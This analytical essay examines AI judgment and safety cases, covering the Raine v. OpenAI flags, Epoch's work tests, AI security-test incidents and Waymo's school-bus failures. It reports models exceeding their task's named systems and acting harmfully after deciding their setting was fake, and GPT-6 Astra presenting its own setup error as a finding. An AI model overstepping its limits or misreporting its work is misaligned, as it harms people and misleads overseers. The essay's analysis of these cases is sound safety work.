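Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's automated checks flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%. It alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week to more than 20, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

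OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

The dispute involves a detector that scores messages for signs of self-harm, a chat model that writes the replies, and a company rule for what should happen when a score is high. Each can fail separately, and the chat model doesn't necessarily receive the detector's score.

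If the allegation about the flags is accurate, the detector identified the danger many times, but the rule for acting on its scores did not produce an adequate response. Even a rule that ignored every score below 90% would have been triggered 23 times. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals, if accurate, suggests that the chat model often detected the danger too. The disagreement would then be partly about whether it was enough to keep repeating advice that was not working. But if a user says that a question is research for a story, the chat model may be misled even when the detector is not.

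Ending the conversation may not be the right rule, because it could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, and a detector of self-harm content will also flag a student discussing a novel. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would end 100,000 harmless ones. A company can choose a milder response at a low score and a stronger one, such as bringing in a trained person, when high scores accumulate. Such a rule would take into account the rise that the complaint describes, which a rule that considered each message separately would miss.

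The number of flags also doesn't show what OpenAI's systems did with them at the time. Internal logs could show whether the scores reached the chat model or any employee, and what the company had set its systems to do next. Without those logs, the complaint gives better grounds for asking about the rule than for drawing conclusions about the chat model's judgment.

### Good data and the wrong finding

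Errors of judgment also occur in ordinary work, where they are easier to study and do less harm. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. The score is the share of requirements met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November. None met the standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

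An earlier round, published in October, consisted of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that involved judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

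In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Astra had noticed the blank answers and had set the limit itself, so it had the information it needed, but it misjudged the cause of the blanks and therefore their importance. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup once a fifth of the runs came back empty. In the same round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's clean style but put so much information into a graphic that it was hard to read. That could be a failure to prioritise, but it could also be weak visual perception, since a model that cannot see clutter well will not remove it.

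No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The remaining tasks are therefore better for studying how models fail than for estimating how much office work they can do. Some of the missed requirements may also concern facts or technical skill rather than judgment.

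### Missing knowledge, misleading instructions or training

Lack of knowledge does little to explain the security incidents. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence, and Opus 4.7 stated that its target was real. Asking Astra separately why a strict output limit might produce blank answers would test whether lack of knowledge explains its behaviour in Epoch's experiment. If it gave the right reason, it had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

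The false instructions explain more, especially at the start. Suppose a model reasonably starts by assigning a 0.1% chance to its surroundings being real, then gets three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise from 1:999 to 1,000:999, or a chance of about 50%. A model that explains away each piece separately never reaches that figure. So false instructions can excuse a model for first believing it is in a simulation, but not for still believing it after hours of contrary evidence. They explain the internal research model's behavior better than Mythos 5's, because the internal model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found some evidence that pointed the wrong way, such as replies that seemed impossibly fast.

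The evidence on whether training caused the biased reasoning is mixed. Many training exercises use imitation websites, where models are right to conclude that nothing is real, and this may have made them too ready to conclude the same elsewhere. But if training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, we would expect it to become more common during training, and in Mythos 5's training, mild forms fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0%.

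But training can teach a model when to stop. Anthropic built exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more exercises of this general kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In simulated versions of the security tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake, which was true in these tests.

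A model's own recent actions also seem to affect whether it follows an instruction. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder. An instruction that works at the start of a short test may therefore have little effect hours into a long task.

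Pressure to finish probably contributed too, because the internal research model behaved differently when it had permission to quit. The researchers replayed its run with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty if the reason was valid. The model quit within four turns every time when the replay started at the point where its target disappeared. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when the replay started later, at the point where it was already debating whether the internet was real.

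## What a sound safety argument has to show

The argument that a system is safe because it has superhuman perception leaves out a premise, that the system's judgment is good enough. That premise is too vague to test, but engineers can test narrower claims, for example that a car detects a certain hazard in time, or that it then prioritizes its goals correctly. If each claim needs its own evidence, a company cannot use impressive results on sensor range to make up for a lack of evidence about the car's decisions.

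### One school bus, six claims

Waymo's difficulties with school buses are a good worked example because its cars failed at more than one stage. The table lists claims a company might make about a robotaxi that meets a school bus stopped with its signals on. The claims and tests are illustrations, not Waymo's own.

| Stage | Claim | Test that would support it | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
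| Detection | The car detects the bus, its lights and its stop arm early enough to stop | Staged approaches from every side, in glare, rain and darkness | A car first registers the stop arm when it is too close to stop |
| Prediction | The car allows for a child stepping out from behind the bus | Simulated children appear from hidden positions at varied moments | A car plans a path past the bus that is safe only if nobody appears |
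| Priorities | While the signals are active, waiting outranks clearing the way | The same bus with different pressures, such as a queue behind or a driver sounding a horn | A car that has registered the stop arm drives on |
| Recognition of limits | A car that cannot tell whether the signals are active stays stopped and asks | Testers cover more and more of the stop arm and compare the car's confidence with how often it is right | A car is confident that the signals are off when they are on |
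| Handover | One wrong or late answer from a remote assistant does not release the car | Testers send the car wrong answers, late answers and no answers | A car passes the bus after a wrong "No" |
| Outcomes | Illegal passes occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | A count of encounters and passes, checked against the buses' own cameras | More passes than the claim allows |

The illegal passes of autumn 2025 would have refuted the claim about priorities, and the remote assistant's wrong answer in January 2026 would have refuted the one about handover.

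Engineers can test the first five claims with no children present, but testing the claim about outcomes requires real encounters. If a fleet makes no illegal passes in n encounters, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters with no illegal passes. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped bus a week, that would take ten weeks. But this calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. A fleet running one program could handle 30,000 ordinary stops correctly and then fail at every bus with an unfamiliar kind of stop arm.

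Evidence on each stage also makes the final count more informative. Suppose the tests suggest that errors at all stages together should produce 3 illegal passes per 100,000 encounters, or about 6 in 200,000. If cameras record 25 in 200,000 encounters, at least one claim is wrong, but a company that only wanted to beat human drivers would see no reason to investigate if those drivers would have passed the buses far more often.

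### UL 4600

The best-known guide to writing such an argument is UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition in April 2020. The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case and gives long lists of topics to consider, but it sets no braking test that a car must pass. According to a clause reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient", and developers are expected to add topics of their own.

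*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the standard leaves the developer to define "safe." This is sensible for a standard that covers many products, but a company could follow it and still set its safety target too low. A reviewer therefore has to question the target as well as the argument for meeting it.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which a company keeps measuring after release to check whether its safety claims still hold. Several would come from the right-hand column of the table. For example, if a car detected a school bus's stop arm and drove on, that would count against the claim about priorities, whether or not a child was nearby.

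ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) sets out the standard's scope, which assumes that nobody needs to intervene in normal driving. Normal driving includes encountering a school bus that is picking up children, so a car that regularly needed a person to read the bus's signals would not fit that assumption well.

### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready. One compares the software with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start. Another turns traffic laws into testable requirements and compares the cars' compliance rate to a target. Others cover predicted collisions, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring after release.

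A criterion called impeded progress covers improper stops and delays to other vehicles. It could conflict with the criterion on traffic law when a car waits for a stopped school bus, unless Waymo counts the wait as a proper stop.

The paper gives no numerical targets, because its authors think that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo checks compliance with traffic law, but not how many illegal passes would block a release. Waymo has people who did not develop or run the tests write its safety case, which should reduce bias, but these people still work for Waymo.

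Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (June 2025) says the company applies the same analysis before every safety-relevant software update. Two months later, Waymo released the software that sent cars past school buses. Either the review missed the fault or Waymo did not consider the update safety-relevant. A good description of a review process is only modest evidence that the process will catch a particular error.

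Approval also determines how much driving the new software does. Waymo can introduce it gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and drive fewer miles in cities it understands less well. A cap limits the harm from faults that nobody has found yet, though it does not improve the car's judgment.

### Testing perception and choice separately

Planning-aware measures weight each detection error by its effect on what the car does next, so missing a stop arm counts more than missing a parked car across the road. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) describes a method that calculates how sensitive the car's plan is to each road user and sorts errors by that sensitivity.

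*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) also counts some perception errors that don't change the car's path. In one example, a car passes two nearby obstacles in the same way with or without the error. But the error changes the planner's score for that path, so in slightly different traffic the planner might have chosen a bad one.

These measures score a detection error by its effect on the plan, so the scores depend on what the planner responds to. If a planner ignores stop arms, failing to detect one doesn't change the plan, and the error counts as harmless. A good score supports the claim about detection only if other tests have shown that the planner responds to what it should.

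Engineers can test the planner's priorities by holding perception fixed and changing which response is right. In simulation, they give the planner perfect information about the same bus in the same place, then vary one fact at a time. The car should wait while the stop arm is out, but go on carefully once the arm has folded and the lights are off, or if a police officer waves it through. A car that always stopped for buses would pass the first test and fail the others. Waymo's criterion on traffic law comes closest to this kind of test, although Favarò and colleagues do not describe giving the planner perfect information.

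Scenario tests cover only situations somebody thought of. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore asks for an argument about unknown scenarios as well as known ones. Waymo looks at how often its engineers still discover new kinds of scenario that could cause serious injury, which helps estimate how often unfamiliar hazards will occur. For example, if 1,000 recorded hazards include 30 kinds seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, is that roughly 3% of future hazards will be of kinds never seen before. That estimate could be too low in a new city with a different mix of hazards.

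### Restricting where and when a system operates

When a claim about judgment is hard to support, a company can narrow the operating domain so that the car rarely needs that judgment. For example, two school districts asked Waymo to keep its robotaxis away from schools at pick-up time. A company that did this would still have to show that its cars follow the restriction and can handle exceptions, such as a bus on a school trip at 11 a.m.

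California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions. This is fairly easy for a boundary on a map, but harder for weather, because the car has to recognise when the rain is too heavy. Koopman and Widen argue that recognising such limits is harder than stopping safely afterwards. For example, a car whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow, and might register no uncertainty. A restriction can reduce the number of difficult choices, but the safety argument still has to show that the car can recognise its limits.

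### California's safety-case rule

For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, and they have tended to submit general descriptions of their products, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California's rules of April 2026 are stricter. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars must submit a comprehensive description of its safety case and the evidence behind it. The description must cover malfunctions, weaknesses in the intended design, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations.

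The state can ask outside experts to review the case. The state must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules do not define this term. Reviewers can therefore demand evidence on every stage or accept much less.

Any judgment that a driverless car is safe has to depend mostly on the safety case, because the required test mileage is small. Before deploying a driverless car of ordinary size, a company must test it for 50,000 miles without a driver. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, people would have about 0.2 crashes over that distance, so a test without crashes would be very weak evidence that the car is safe.

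In California, a company must update its safety case and get approval before it expands to a new area or type of road, extends its hours, or raises its cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph. Software updates as such are not on the list, so an update like Waymo's in August 2025, which changed how the cars behaved on streets where they already drove, would apparently not require a new application. For that kind of change, the state relies mainly on reports made afterwards, and can then shrink the fleet, limit its hours or require a person in each car.

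### Trials in medicine and with chatbots

In medicine, a study of detection accuracy covers only the first stage, while a randomised trial of outcomes covers every stage, including the effects of any automation bias and unnecessary treatment. But running a trial for every new version would be impractical. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. A developer could have replaced the software several times in that period. A reasonable compromise is to run a trial once, then check each new version on stored images. If the new version marks the same cancers with no more false alarms, the trial result probably still applies. It may not apply if the developer changes how the marks appear on the screen, because radiologists may then respond to them differently.

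For chatbots, question sets correspond to detection studies and trials with users to outcome trials. Companies can run thousands of questions on a new model in a day, whereas Bean and colleagues tested models in a user trial in 2024 and published the results in 2026. But a question set can stand in for a trial only if its scores predict what happens to users, and exam scores did not in that study. Developers would first need to find a test that does, perhaps one that gives the model an incomplete account of the symptoms. They would then need to confirm the link with another user trial whenever they substantially change how the chatbot asks questions.

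The trial also needs a control group of people who do whatever they would have done without the chatbot. Many would search the internet or do nothing, so comparing the chatbot's advice only with a doctor's could make it look more harmful than it is.

### Is a low rate of harm enough?

One view is that if a company proved its cars cause far less harm than human drivers, it would not matter how they achieved this. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well in a trial that researchers stop early, because continuing to withhold it would be unethical.

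This view gets a lot right. Outcomes include the effects of mistakes that no engineer thought to test for, and delay also harms people. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A regulator who required a full explanation before allowing any driving would have had to accept most of those additional crashes.

Scenario tests cannot replace outcome data. Koopman notes that US recalls deal with identifiable defects, so a car with a high crash rate but no specific fault would not be recalled.

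Schneier also quotes an opponent who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. That comparison is weak because trial monitors compare deaths among patients who receive the drug with deaths among those who do not. A better objection is that a car's software, unlike a drug, keeps changing after it has been tested.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers. They treat this as one of several requirements, and a car must meet all of them to be acceptably safe. Judging safety by outcomes also requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, and proposals they cite range from 10% safer than human drivers to a hundred times safer.

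Their first objection is that improving safety overall does not excuse negligence. Suppose a study found that rolling through stop signs reduced rear-end collisions enough to improve safety overall. A company that programmed its cars to do so would still be breaking the law, and would be negligent if one of them hit a pedestrian. The law judges the particular act, so having saved a thousand lives does not excuse a homicide.

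This is a strong argument for making the company pay for the harm and correct the behaviour, but a weaker one for removing the whole fleet, just as one surgeon's negligence is seldom a reason to close a hospital.

Average risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman and Widen imagine that total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. On Koopman's approximate US figures, total deaths would fall from 40,000 to 20,000 a year, but pedestrian deaths would rise from about 7,500 to 15,000. Deaths among everyone else would fall by about 85%.

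Koopman often argues that the public would not accept such a result. That may be true, but the public can be wrong, and rejecting the cars would lead to 20,000 more deaths a year. The moral objection is stronger, because pedestrians, many of whom would never use the cars, would face twice the danger so that other people could travel more safely.

A company can often reduce the harm to pedestrians without giving up the wider benefit, for example by making its vehicles slow down near crossings. A limit on pedestrian risk gives it a reason to do so, while the overall average may not. The company has to choose between the two only when no such fix exists, and neither side has an easy answer for that case.

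*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN and EU regulations both use human driving as their baseline but leave unclear how to deal with anything beyond overall accident statistics.

What makes a car safe also matters because buying a car with a driving-automation feature could be a good decision even if switching the feature on is a bad one. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of early users of one such feature. After adjustment, their estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off, although the cars were reportedly still much safer than the average US vehicle, which lacked comparable safety equipment.

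### Rare disasters, updates and new cities

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but every car in a fleet can share the same fault. Suppose a company updates its software monthly, and each update has a 1% chance of causing 50 serious-injury crashes before engineers can withdraw it. The company would have about an 89% chance of getting through a year without a faulty update, and its record would look excellent. Averaged over many years, however, these faults would cause six serious-injury crashes a year.

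At two million miles a week, human drivers would have about 22 serious crashes a year by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about one based on their record. Adding the hypothetical disaster would raise Waymo's average to about seven, which is still about two thirds below the human benchmark, instead of 95% below it. Koopman and Widen are therefore right that a good record can miss an important risk, but the risk would have to be considerably larger to make the cars more dangerous than human drivers.

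Each update also raises the question of how many earlier miles still count. If a company replaces its software every six weeks, each version covers 12 million miles at the same weekly distance. Over those miles, the human rates used earlier give these figures:

| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 45 | Practically zero |
| Serious injury | 2.6 | 8% |
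| Death | 0.3 | 77% |

A company can therefore check injury crashes separately for each software version, but it has to combine data from many versions to learn much about deaths. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo uses earlier driving data when it considers the old version's behaviour still relevant. Engineers could test whether it is by replaying old encounters with the new software. The old miles remain good evidence if the new software makes the same choices in nearly all of them, but if it often behaves differently around buses, for example, even a long record of driving around buses is weak evidence about the new version.

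Expanding to a new city also weakens the evidence, because even unchanged software will face different roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a good record on one type could be a poor guide to safety on another. A company can begin with a small fleet in a new city and record how its cars respond to school buses, road closures and emergency vehicles. These encounters are much more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a local problem while few cars are exposed to it.
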